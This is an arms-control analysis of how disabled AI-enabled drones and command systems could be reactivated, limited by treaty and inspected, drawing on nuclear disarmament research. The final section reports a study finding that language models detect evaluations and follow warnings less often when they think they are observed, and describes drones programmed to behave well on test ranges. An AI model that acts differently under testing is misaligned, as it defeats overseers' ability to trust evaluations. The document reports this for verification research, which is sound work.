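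The office that would do much of the independent testing is now far smaller. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to operate with 30 civilian posts. It previously had 126 authorised posts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports the GAO's finding that the test office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. In February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Some programmes had left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of their tests. The GAO warned that faults could go undetected but did not report a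 known case.

Two former directors of the office think the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can test it under realistic conditions. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026), which they wrote with a third engineer, describes a naval experiment in which an over-the-air update delivered a new capability quickly, but checking that it worked with everything else took a long time. The paper also reports that the Pentagon has awarded contracts for new drone prototypes as little as 110 days after the initial concept, compared with 12 to 18 months under the older process. Both men have a professional attachment to the office, but the GAO figures and the Aegis schedule also support their view.

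People and organisations still take longer than software. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial capability, about a year after the announcement, even though the planners are treating the work as urgent.

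All these figures are American, and an agreement would need equivalent ones for China, Russia and other parties. The two Navy officials in Breaking Defense write that in recent combat, from Ukraine to the Red Sea, an advantage can vanish in weeks, days or hours. A state at war would therefore resist a delay of several months, but this doesn't show how quickly Ukrainian units get new software. The White House memorandum accuses unnamed competitors of deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, but gives no times for them. It directs the intelligence agencies to collect more on how foreign states use AI. American figures are therefore a poor basis for a delay meant to bind all parties equally. Each party would have to declare its own times, and the others would need some reason to believe them.

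### The steps of reactivation

Reactivation should normally be quicker than first fielding, because the work of building and integrating the model is already done. After a government gives the order, technicians restore the software and any missing hardware, signals staff reconnect the data links, and crews refresh their training. Other teams bring up the munitions and fit them to each drone once it is complete.

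Most of this work can begin as soon as the order arrives, so the slowest task determines the total delay. If the hardware takes 20 days and the software takes an hour, loading the software faster would not shorten it. If the hardware is already in place, the slowest task might be moving munitions or retraining crews.

The owner can also do some of the work before giving the order. It can keep crews in practice on simulators, store munitions next to the drones and leave the data links running. A treaty that only required the drones to stay disabled would allow all of these steps, even though they would shorten the reactivation time. Drafters should assume that a state has already taken every preparatory step the treaty allows. The agreed delay then has to come from work the state can do only after breaking the disabled condition, such as refitting a part that inspectors know is missing.

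### A formula for restoring a fleet

A simple formula gives the time needed to restore *k* systems:

**reactivation time = set-up time + *k* ÷ *r***

Here *r* is the number of systems the owner can restore per day. Set-up time covers everything that must happen before the first one is restored, such as passing on the order and assembling the crews. The formula assumes a steady rate. If each drone needs work from several teams in turn, the slowest team sets that rate.

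In an illustrative fleet of 2,000 drones, each drone is missing a part that takes 2 hours to refit. One crew can restore 5 drones in a 10-hour day, so 20 crews can restore 100 a day and need 20 days for the whole fleet, plus set-up time. If the drones are complete but their software is locked, the owner might unlock them all with one message and have the fleet ready in less than an hour.

| Illustrative method | 500 drones | 2,000 drones |
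|---|---|---|
| Refitting a part, 20 crews | 5 days | 20 days |
| Refitting a part, 100 crews | 1 day | 4 days |
| Software unlock sent to all | under 1 hour | under 1 hour |

The value of *k* that matters for a treaty is the militarily significant number, which may be much smaller than the fleet. In the earlier example, the other side needed 18 days to detect a reactivation, assess it and respond. A 20-day reactivation time for all 2,000 drones would satisfy the timing condition only if the owner needed the whole fleet to gain a worthwhile advantage. If 500 were enough, they would be ready in 5 days and the condition would fail by 13 days. To stretch those 5 days to 20, negotiators could limit the owner to 5 crews or choose a part that takes 8 hours to fit.

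A limit on crews would be hard to trust because a state could train more mechanics for some permitted purpose and move them to the drones in a crisis. With 100 crews, it would restore the first 500 drones in a day. The delay would be more reliable if every drone had to pass through a scarce machine or a specialised workshop, provided that the state could not secretly build a second one.

The two sides may also dispute the refitting time. Suppose the owner takes 2 hours to refit a drone in front of foreign observers. It has an incentive to work slowly, because a slow demonstration makes its force look safer than it is. If a hurried crew could do the job in 40 minutes, 20 crews would restore 300 drones a day and finish the whole fleet in less than a week. The other side should therefore base its calculation on the fastest time it considers physically possible, and treat the demonstrated time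 as an upper limit.

With the software unlock, the number of drones hardly affects the delay. The owner restores them all at once, so the term *k* ÷ *r* almost disappears, leaving mainly the set-up time. Reloading missiles one by one made nuclear de-alerting slow to reverse, but a software lock has no similar bottleneck. The owner could add a waiting period before the unlocking message goes out, but a government in a hurry could cancel the wait unless something outside its control enforced it.

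The figure of less than an hour assumes that every drone is switched on and connected. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Execs Say Navy UV Fleets Need Rapid, Secure Updating* summarises the closest thing to such a system in recent American writing, a proposal by two executives at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Software aboard each unmanned vehicle would work out which updates it needed, fetch them from a cloud service and install them with very little human help. For vehicles without a connection, technicians would download the updates to laptops and pass them on by tactical radio.

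Storing drones switched off and disconnected would bring back only a little manual work. If a crew needed 5 minutes to switch on and connect each one, 20 crews could handle 2,400 in a 10-hour day. The whole fleet would be ready within a day, far less than the 18 days the other side needs.

### Four things a treaty could limit

A **minimum reactivation time** fits the timing condition most directly, because it sets the left-hand side of the inequality. Its main gap is that it applies only to systems the parties have agreed to disable. A state could leave its 2,000 old drones in storage, buy 2,000 of a new type and keep those ready.

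A **notice period before fielding** would deal with the new type. A state would announce the system a fixed number of days before giving it to a military unit, giving the others time to prepare. But a notice creates no physical obstacle, so a state with a finished weapon in a warehouse could field it on the day it decides to cheat. A state could also comply but defeat the purpose by sending notices for every project it has and waiting for the periods to run out, after which it could field any of them without further warning. Drafters could limit this by making each notice expire, so that a state that did not field the system within, say, three months would have to start again.

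A **cap on units fielded per month** limits how fast a new force can grow. With a cap of 100 drones a month, a state would need five months to field 500. This could work for drones, which inspectors can count, but it has two weaknesses. A state can build and store drones without giving them to units, then issue them all in a crisis. It can also stay within the cap for years using a permitted AI model, then send a new model to every drone in service on the same day without fielding any more drones. A monthly cap does almost nothing to restrain a command system, because one copy can direct a whole force.

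Unlike the other limits, a **mandatory testing period** can make a state's own weapons safer even if its rival cheats. But it is hard to prove to the rival that the tests took place. In 2026 the Pentagon's test office removed all its public reports from its website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an official explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. A government that will not show old test reports to its own public is unlikely to give new ones to a rival. The rival might be able to confirm that 90 days had passed, but not that any testing had taken place.

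A testing period also requires a clear distinction between testing a weapon and fielding it, and that distinction is becoming less clear. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) suggests that front-line units could try out small updates alongside proven systems, in a controlled and reversible way. This makes engineering sense because faults often appear only in realistic conditions, but it complicates arms control because a unit that has spent three months testing a new weapon also knows how to fight with it.

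No source proposes a particular combination of limits for AI-enabled systems, but limits could be combined to cover each other's gaps. A minimum reactivation time based on physical work would cover existing systems, and a notice period would cover new types, which the reactivation time would miss. A monthly cap could also help with drones and other countable weapons. Testing is worth requiring for safety, but a rival could not rely on it for warning.

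### What counts as a new system

A notice period, a monthly cap and a testing period all need a rule for deciding when a system is new. This was easier to decide when a new weapon meant a new airframe or hull. The Navy plans six deliveries within one build of Aegis, numbered from Baseline 9.2.0 to 9.3, and a drafter could call them one system or six. The Red Sea changes are even harder to classify. If each of the 55 had required 30 days' notice, three or four would have been waiting at any time, and some crews would have gone into combat with faults the Navy already knew how to fix.

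The strictest rule would treat a system as new after any change to its software files. Inspectors could apply it without argument, because comparing hashes would reveal any change. But the rule would apply even to minor repairs, so militaries would probably refuse or ignore it.

Drafters could instead call a system new when it gains an ability that the treaty limits, which is closer to what the other side fears. Schmidt and Guertin point out that a single drone can move from reconnaissance to electronic attack by loading different software, a change that would matter a great deal although the aircraft looked the same. But someone has to judge what the software can do, and a retrained model may have abilities that its developers never tested.

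A middle course is to count a system as new when its owner replaces or retrains the AI model, but not when ordinary code or settings change. The Stockdale's radar adjustments would then require no notice, while a new language model in Maven would. But settings can matter as much as models. A drone might be set to attack only when its software is 95 per cent certain of the target. If an officer lowers that threshold to 60 per cent, the drone will attack far more often with the same model. The rule would have to list a few such settings and treat changes to them as new fielding too.

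Militaries already keep some of the records such a rule would need. Under Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance covers AI that helps write software, not necessarily the model inside a weapon, but a similar log for weapons would be a modest extension. The Navy officials in Breaking Defense say programmes now also report how long it takes to deliver and certify an update. The January strategy requires monthly figures on how quickly its main AI projects deploy their work.

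Even with a good log, a state that makes 45 permitted changes in a year may end up with a very different weapon, although no single change required notice. Negotiators could address this by requiring the current version to be compared, say every six months, with the last declared version as well as the previous one. Repairs could then go through at once, but a series of them would still require notice once the total change was large enough. The parties would have to agree on that threshold, which for a trained model probably requires testing its behaviour, since two models can differ in almost every parameter and still select the same targets.

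## Choosing how a system is disabled

How an owner disables its drones determines what crews have to do to each one to restore it, and therefore how fast they can restore the fleet. Some measures also remove functions that the treaty permits, and others gather drones or munitions where an enemy can bomb them.

### Seven measures, from an order to destruction

The lightest measure is for a government to order its units not to let the software choose targets. It can withdraw the order within minutes, and because nothing about the drones changes, a rival has to trust the government's word. When the United States was negotiating the shutdown of North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon in 2007, its chief negotiator, Christopher Hill, called a similar restraint "political disablement" and wanted physical disablement as well. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*,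 explain that North Korea could restart a sealed reactor only by breaking an agreement and expelling inspectors. Doing so would have real consequences, but a government preparing for war may be willing to accept them.

A software lock goes slightly further and can block target selection while leaving navigation and video working. Mittelsteadt proposes inspections based on this kind of division to check that AI cannot control particular subsystems, such as those governing the use of force. But whoever holds the code can lift the lock in minutes. If the owner deletes the model from each vehicle, the owner also has to reload it, which takes a day at most in the earlier example.

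After a processor or sensor is removed, someone with tools has to visit every drone to reinstall it. The owner could make reinstallation slower by cutting the connectors instead of unplugging them, much as workers at Yongbyon cut two of the four steam lines into the plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It is difficult to find a part that serves only the function being limited. The camera that guides the targeting software may also be the one a human pilot looks through, and the processor may also handle navigation. If the part is an ordinary commercial chip, the owner can buy spares.

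Storing munitions separately resembles storing warheads away from missiles. But many drones carry munitions that other aircraft also use, so a state could keep plenty of them near the front for permitted purposes. A one-way attack drone may also have its explosive built in. Where separation is possible, it prevents armed flights under human control as well as autonomous ones. Moving whole vehicles to distant depots is more restrictive, because the owner also can't use them for reconnaissance or training.

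How long the effect of destroying a system lasts depends on how quickly factories can replace it. If Russia's factories could produce attack drones as fast as Russia launched them in October 2025, they would replace 2,000 destroyed drones in less than two weeks.

| Measure | Illustrative time to restore 2,000 drones | Cost to the owner | What an outsider can see | Effect on safety and permitted uses |
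|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order not to use a function | Minutes | None | Nothing | None |
| Software lock | Under 1 hour | Very low | Nothing without access to the drone's computer | None, if the lock covers only one function |
| Deleting the model from the drone | Under 1 hour if connected, 1 day if switched off | Low | On inspection, that the model is absent from that drone | Drone still flies under human control |
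| Removing a processor or sensor | 20 days | Labour and storage of parts | On inspection, a missing part | May disable navigation or piloting; drones can stay dispersed |
| Storing munitions separately | 7 days | Depots, guards and transport | Depots and convoys by satellite; contents on inspection | No armed use at all; depots become targets |
| Storing whole drones away from units | 10 days | As above, plus lost training | Large movements by satellite | No use at all; depots become targets |
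| Destruction | 2 months | The price of the fleet | The destruction, if observers attend | No use until the owner rebuilds |

These times are based on the same 20 crews, 10-hour days and 2-hour refit as before. A crew needs half an hour to arm a drone, and the munitions take two days to arrive. Trucks bring back 200 stored drones a day, and a factory builds 1,000 a month. The order would change with other assumptions. Here, a missing part delays the fleet longer than distant storage does, although storage looks more drastic.

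Only the missing part and destruction would take longer to reverse than the 18 days the other side needed in the earlier example. If 500 drones are enough to matter, no measure in the table would take more than 18 days to reverse, because the factory could replace that many in 15 days.

Combining measures adds little warning time. If some teams refit parts while others follow with munitions, the fleet takes only as long as the slower job, which is still about 20 days. If the same 20 crews have to do both jobs, each drone takes two and a half hours and the fleet takes 25 days. Combining measures is more useful as protection against cheating, because a state that has secretly bought spare processors would still have to fetch the munitions.

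Most of the measures in the table do not help with a command system, which has no munitions, may run on ordinary computers and may need only one working copy. If its owner removes the servers from one headquarters, a data centre elsewhere can take over. The owner could instead remove the data link between the planning software and the weapons, so that staff must pass on each target by hand. That would slow the system, but technicians could probably restore the link quickly and without being observed. None of the seven measures gives a long, observable delay for a command system, which is a serious gap.

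### Why deleting a model proves little

A government can delete a targeting model from 2,000 drones in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in a safe. The inspectors can confirm that the model is gone from the drones they examine. To rule out other copies, they would have to search every computer and drive belonging to the armed forces, their contractors and their allies, and even then they could miss one.

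An honest government also cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy of a model, and it may have missed some, because developers save intermediate versions during training and computer systems make backups automatically. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing selected training data from language models, notes that leaving the data out of the store used to rebuild the model does not establish that it has gone from backups, caches, saved versions or other copies. The owner in that case is trying to erase the data, whereas a treaty partner would want proof about whole models from an owner that might have a reason to hide one.

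Nuclear disarmament can partly avoid this problem because a warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. A state can convert its surplus uranium into reactor fuel, and then has to produce more before it can rearm. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, estimate that disposing of both materials would add at least two to five years to the time needed to make an appreciable number of warheads. A targeting model has no comparable ingredient. Recordings of real combat are hard to collect, but a state that has them can copy them as easily as the model.

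Even a state that had deleted every copy could find a substitute. It could train a new model on stored data, buy one from a contractor or adapt a commercial one, as the Pentagon has considered doing for Maven. Adapting and testing a replacement takes time, but a government in a hurry could skip much of the testing.

Deletion still stops a crew from using the forbidden function by accident or on its own initiative, and an inspector who finds the model on a drone has found a clear violation. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly treats verification of software in general as difficult but possible by several methods. But deletion provides hardly any warning time. That time has to come from things the owner cannot copy, such as parts, trained people and the organisations that bring them together.

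Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses research on large technical systems to explain what a weapons programme needs in order to return: materials, skills, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are worth having. In what he calls weak decline, a technology falls out of use but these elements survive, so reversal can be straightforward. In strong decline, the elements have broken up and people have to relearn what their predecessors knew. A drone unit that has lost its software but keeps spare parts nearby and still trains its crews on simulators is in weak decline at most.

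An agreement could therefore require a state to disband the crews it had trained for autonomous attack, or to give the drones to one military service and the removed parts to another. Both steps would slow a reactivation, but neither is reliable alone. A rival cannot check how much the former crews remember, and a government can cancel the rule on who holds the parts in a single afternoon. Dividing custody is more useful if the parts are also stored 500 kilometres from the drones, because the state then has to move them before it can reactivate the system.

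### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Research on irreversible nuclear disarmament deals with the same choice on a larger scale. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted irreversibility as a principle in 2000 without agreeing what it meant. In 2011 VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, published the report by Cliff and colleagues, which the Swiss foreign ministry had commissioned. They treated irreversibility as a scale, based on how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. They rejected the dictionary meaning because any state with enough determination and resources can rearm. A state that dismantles its warheads but keeps everything else is near the bottom of the scale, and one that abandons its whole nuclear infrastructure is at the top.

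Cliff and colleagues thought the main benefit of irreversibility was arguably predictability, because a government can judge a threat better if it can estimate how long its rival would need to rebuild. They also separated irreversibility from verification, which diplomats tend to mention together. Monitoring can reveal a reversal and may deter one, but it does not physically prevent it. In the timing condition, irreversibility lengthens the reactivation time and monitoring shortens the detection delay.

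The report's account of Yongbyon includes a rare observation of how long it took to undo a disabling measure. Washington wanted steps that would take North Korea about a year to reverse. The parties agreed on eleven, covering a reactor, a fuel factory and the plant that extracts plutonium, and workers had completed eight by April 2009. But during a dispute in September 2008, North Korean specialists put the disabled equipment back into the plutonium plant within two to three weeks. Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford professor who visited the site several times, reported that the North Koreans had kept all the equipment they removed.

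The one-year estimate applied to the whole complex, so this does not mean it was wrong by a factor of twenty. The reactor, which had lost its cooling tower, was still idle when Hecker returned in late 2010. But North Korea could obtain more plutonium without the reactor, from spent fuel it already had. It expelled the monitors in April 2009, announced the same month that it had restarted the plutonium plant, and said in September that it had nearly finished processing the fuel. Cliff and colleagues still judge that disablement slowed North Korea down considerably more than an earlier freeze had.

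For AI-enabled military systems, the case suggests that negotiators should measure the shortest time needed to restore the function they fear, not the time needed to restore everything. If a state has disabled its drones' navigation, targeting and communications but needs only targeting to attack, negotiators should measure the time needed to restore targeting. Where the owner keeps the removed parts also matters. The 2008 dispute also made the later restart easier, because the specialists tested the plant for leaks and did maintenance before disabling it again. A drone force that restores its systems once, even briefly, will probably do it faster the next time.

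Research on irreversibility picked up again in the 2020s. According to the University of York, where Ritchie led two of the projects, Britain and Norway have funded research and dialogue since 2021. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), the report of a conference backed by both governments, described irreversibility as less developed than transparency and verification, the other two principles treaty members endorsed in 2010. Wilton Park held four such meetings between 2022 and 2025.

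Much of the argument was about definitions. Rebecca Davis Gibbons thought progress required an agreed vision or definition, while Alice Spilman thought a single detailed vision was neither necessary nor possible. Mayhew and colleagues, who reviewed these exchanges for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), concluded that the search for a common definition brings diminishing returns. The parties to a treaty will define the term themselves. Negotiators on AI could avoid this dispute by writing a number of days into the treaty.

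The VCDNP study divides nuclear disarmament into nine steps and rates how hard each would be to reverse, generally counting a state as rearmed once it has made ten weapons. Removing warheads and disabling the missiles or aircraft that carry them receives the lowest rating, "limited". Destroying the warheads' fissile cores is rated "moderate", because a state with a working factory could make an appreciable number again in months to a year. Destroying the factory as well is rated "significant", because it raises the delay to several years. The same reasoning applies to drones. A state that scraps 2,000 of them but keeps the production line can build replacements, so it has given up much less than it seems.

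These ratings are the judgement of one of the three authors, a retired physicist from the US weapons laboratories, and no disarming state has tested them. Mayhew and colleagues expect the time estimates to hold unless manufacturing technology changes a great deal, and they mention that 3D printing might make secret production easier. Estimates for AI would probably go out of date faster, because drones and model training are changing quickly. The parties to an agreement would need to measure its delays again every year or two.

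Mayhew and colleagues describe a trade-off between confidence and feasibility, because the measures that are hardest to undo also tend to need the most intrusive checks and cost the most, which makes agreement less likely. For example, almost all missiles and aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons can also carry conventional ones. Converting them to carry only conventional weapons would mean partly dismantling each one and letting inspectors look inside, and it would damage conventional forces so badly that states would probably refuse. Mayhew and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the missiles and aircraft alone and concentrating on the warheads.

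Negotiators on AI cannot rely on removing the model, the counterpart of the warhead, because its owner can copy it. They have to restrict the vehicle instead, even though it also does permitted work. That favours removing a single-purpose part over storing whole drones. It also gives states a reason to design new drones with a separate targeting module, which a crew could remove without grounding the aircraft. A treaty could not assume that existing drones have one.

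### Whether a way back is a defect

In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state, argues that being able to reverse disarmament is not always a weakness. Ford regards complete irreversibility as impossible and doubts that it would always be desirable. When the United States cut its arsenal after the Cold War, it kept a modest reserve of warheads that it had taken out of service but not dismantled. Ford argues that without this reserve, the United States would have cut its deployed forces much more slowly and might have stopped sooner.

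Ford also thinks that losing the ability to produce weapons can be dangerous. The United States shrank its weapons factories until they could only maintain the existing arsenal, and he fears that this has encouraged Russia and China to build up their arsenals, knowing that the United States would struggle to compete. Both arguments depend on what would have happened otherwise. The reserve existed, and Defense Secretary William Perry described the policy in 1994 as partly a hedge against an uncertain future, which supports the first argument. Ford offers little evidence for the second beyond the build-ups themselves, and Russia and China may have had other reasons for them.

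Ritchie uses nuclear testing as an example of keeping a way back. The United States stopped its explosive tests in 1992, and President Clinton later signed a treaty banning them. To reassure sceptics in Congress, he promised to keep the ability to resume testing and said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if a serious fault in a critical weapon required it. The Senate rejected the treaty anyway in 1999. Ritchie concludes that the commitment to stop testing depended on having a plausible way to resume, and that this was very hard to maintain. He doubts that disarmed states could keep a weapons programme on standby for long, and thinks this makes lasting disarmament more achievable.

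An older dispute was over whether disarmed states should be allowed to keep the means to rebuild their weapons. According to Cliff and colleagues, the US National Academy of Sciences saw that allowing this would give states less reason to hide a few weapons as insurance. But permitted work could conceal forbidden work, making cheating easier, and states might rush to rearm in a crisis.

None of these people was writing about AI, and their arguments apply to it unevenly. The point about hidden insurance is persuasive, because if a treaty let each side keep its targeting models openly, neither would have a reason to hide a copy, and inspectors could stop looking for hidden copies they could not find anyway. The treaty would rely on limits on hardware instead. The danger of legal cover is also greater with AI, since a state could fly the same drones under human control every day and keep both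 mechanics and crews in practice.

Ford's argument about reserves suits a warning-time limit well, because a military will probably disable more drones if it knows it can restore them. However, the warheads Ford discussed were slow to restore. A reserve that one encrypted message can reactivate gives its owner the same insurance but gives the rival no time to respond. On this reasoning, a reversible method of disabling drones is acceptable if restoring them is slow for both sides and hard to hide.

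Ford's worry about lost capacity applies less to software than to warheads. Governments are the only customers for nuclear weapons, so the factories decline when orders stop. Civilian companies will keep training AI models whatever limits a treaty places on targeting. But military drone production could decline as he describes, especially if a long agreement left a manufacturer without orders.

For the same reason, Ritchie's strong decline is unlikely to affect the underlying AI, but it may affect the specialised work around it, such as fitting models to weapons and training crews to fight with them. A disabled force might therefore need 20 days to return to service in the agreement's first year and several months in its tenth. The rival would welcome the extra warning, but the owner might not, and would then ask for exercises to keep its crews in practice, which would shorten the delay again.

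Some opponents would reject even a reversible limit. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether, starting from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. Letting a government keep its disabled systems would partly address a fear of losing that power. It would not satisfy a government that expects to gain its advantage by using and improving its systems every day, as CSIS says Russia does in Ukraine.

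### Losing the ability to work without AI

Besides the ease of switching AI-enabled systems back on, another difficulty is that a force may have come to depend on them. A headquarters that has reorganised around a system like Maven may have moved the analysts who compiled target lists by hand to other jobs, and its new officers may never have learned to do that work. Disabling the software would then leave the headquarters less capable than it was before it had any AI.

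Suppose a headquarters once had 200 analysts who could prepare 100 targets a day. After adopting AI, it keeps 20 analysts and handles 500 targets a day. If it disables the software, those 20 can prepare about 10 a day, provided they still know how. A training school that produces 30 analysts every three months would need 18 months to replace the missing 180, while restoring the software might take an hour. These figures are illustrative, but after any large cut in staff, restoring the software would be much faster than replacing the analysts.

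There seems to be no public case of a force that came to depend on an AI command system and then had to operate without it, so evidence has to come from other cases. Ritchie's account of American nuclear testing is useful because the government was trying hard to preserve its testing skills. From 1993 it required the weapons laboratories to be able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months of an order. Staff at the Nevada site ran exercises, and managers kept a list of retired specialists they could recall. By 1996 Congress was worried enough to set up a commission on maintaining nuclear weapons expertise.

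The effort did not succeed. A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It concluded that the United States would struggle to meet the required times. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, had written in 2016 that the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Ritchie attributes much of this to the loss of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully learn from a manual.

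Human targeting skills should be easier to preserve than nuclear testing skills. An underground test needs about 15 specialities working together, and the United States had not conducted one for almost 30 years. A military can practise compiling targets by hand at any time and compare the results with the software's. But the testing case shows that a written requirement, exercises and a list of retired staff may not be enough to preserve skills once people stop doing the real work.

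This dependence would make an agreement harder to reach and less stable. A government whose headquarters cannot function without AI has a strong reason to refuse a limit, or to keep a hidden copy in case of war. If it does comply, it may restore the system early in a crisis because its defences are weaker without it. Two states may also depend on AI to different degrees, so that the same rule merely inconveniences one of them but removes most of the other's ability to plan. Timing equivalence would not reveal this difference, since it does not measure how well the two sides cope in the meantime.

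Negotiators could give each side time to rebuild its human staff before its system is disabled, and could require regular exercises without the software. Neither measure threatens a rival much, although a headquarters that can plan well by hand is still a military asset. Both would be easiest for a force that still employs people who remember the old procedures. In the illustrative headquarters, reaching an agreement before the 180 analysts departed would have saved 18 months.

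## Inspecting disabled systems

A state that disables its drones will want to know that its rival has done the same. Satellites can photograph drones, but they cannot show whether a processor is missing or which program is installed, so inspectors have to do much of the checking on the ground. They could count the declared drones, check whether the processor has been removed, compare the installed software's hash with the declared one, request a hardware attestation from each drone, and test how the drone behaves. The later checks reveal more about the AI but depend on more assumptions.

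### Counting drones and checking parts

The owner declares how many drones of each type it keeps at each base so that inspectors can check the count. If it declares 200 at one base and inspectors find 212, they have found a violation. If they find 200, they know that 200 were there that day, but the owner could still move the same drones from base to base ahead of them. To prevent this, the drones would need serial numbers or tags, and the owner would have to halt all movements during a visit. Inspectors also have to recognise each type. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) suggests copying the data exchanges on heavy weapons in Europe, in which states supply photographs of each type and, for tanks, the gun calibre and unladen weight. He would add the size for remotely controlled weapons.

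Counting cannot reveal drones that the owner never declared. Missiles are large and fairly rare, but *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. A state producing drones on that scale could keep 500 undeclared ones in an ordinary warehouse. Counts are more reliable for large drones that need runways and hangars.

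Inspectors learn more about readiness from a missing part. They can open a panel to confirm that the targeting processor is gone, or check that the seal they put on the panel last time is unbroken. An unbroken seal is evidence that the panel stayed closed in the weeks between visits, although inspectors will not discover a broken one until they return. Both checks assume that the drone cannot select targets without the part. Karas doubted the same assumption about missiles, which might have a hidden backup for whatever their owner had removed.

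In a drone, the backup may be an ordinary processor. Mittelsteadt proposed in 2021 that inspectors look for chips designed to run AI, which he expected large drones to need because they have to react quickly. But he warned that a small drone might manage with a general-purpose processor, and that more efficient software could allow other systems to do the same. Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt's caution seems right for small drones, because the processor that flies the drone has to stay on board. Finding an AI chip also proves little, because a drone may use one to steer itself in the last part of its flight after a human has chosen the target.

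### Checking the software

The owner declares the hash of the permitted software when the agreement starts. On each visit, inspectors hash the files on a sample of drones and compare the results with the declared hash. Mittelsteadt thinks forging a file to match an existing hash would take too long, perhaps decades, to be worth the effort.

If the drone's own computer calculates the hash of its software, an owner who wants to cheat can modify the program to return the expected answer. Inspectors would therefore have to read the memory chips with their own equipment and be sure that the drone had no other memory. Even then, a match shows only that the files are the ones the owner declared. If the declared software could already select targets, its hash will still match at every visit.

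Someone therefore has to examine the permitted software before its hash becomes the standard, and AI can now do part of this work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written mathematical proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs show that 239 entry points into these libraries will not cause a crash under stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. They apply to compiled machine code, the form a processor runs, so an inspector could in principle hash the exact file Claude had analysed.

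But a proof about a file does not show that the file is on the drone. Inspectors would still need the hash comparison for that, with all its weaknesses. Each proof also holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions it states, and so far the proofs cover only fairly simple programs on one family of processors. Proving that a program cannot choose a target is much harder than proving that it will not crash. Trained models are harder still to verify, because their behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers learned in training, not on steps an engineer wrote.

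Attestation would spare inspectors from reading memory chips. A protected circuit on the drone, called a root of trust, holds a secret key. As the drone starts, the circuit records a hash of each program that loads, then uses the key to sign a report of the hashes. Inspectors check the signature. A valid report shows that a chip holding that key recorded those hashes, but not that the chip controls the weapon or that the drone has no second computer. Inspectors also have to trust whoever made the chip. A government is unlikely to accept a rival's chip inside its weapons, and the rival has little reason to believe reports signed by a chip that the government made itself.

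The circuit may also have faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a flaw in Caliptra, a root of trust built into chips, that could have let it run unverified firmware. Caliptra's developers patched the flaw before Anthropic published the finding. Until someone found the flaw, a report from an affected chip would have looked as trustworthy as any other.

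Cryptography offers a way to identify a model without trusting the chip. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. It also needs about 290 gigabytes of memory alongside a data-centre chip, which is too much for a small drone. A command system in a data centre might be able to produce proofs for a random sample of replies. However, proving that the permitted model wrote one reply does not show that no forbidden model is running on another server.

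### Testing behaviour

Inspectors could also test what the system does without examining its files. They might fly a drone over dummy targets with the radio link cut and see whether it attacks. An attack would reveal a violation, but a test without one would show only that this drone did not attack under those conditions, with the settings it had during the test. Kallenborn notes that lethal autonomy may be just a setting on a drone that a human otherwise flies.

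The owner could also program the drone to behave well during tests. For example, it might check its position and switch off target selection over the test range. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests.

The language models in command systems may recognise a test without anyone programming them to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that as models improve, they become better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. OpenAI's researchers had compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respected warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to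 84 per cent of the test cases, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

In the test, models respected warnings less often when they thought someone was watching, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for. It respected the warning 61 per cent of the time when it guessed the purpose correctly and 23 per cent when it guessed the opposite.

An error that large, in a direction that is hard to predict, makes a test result a poor basis for judging compliance. Tests are still of some use for comparing models, because the models that did better in this test also tended to do better in real use. The study was about programming work, not weapons. The problem mainly concerns command systems, because the image-recognition software in a small drone does not reason about who is testing it.

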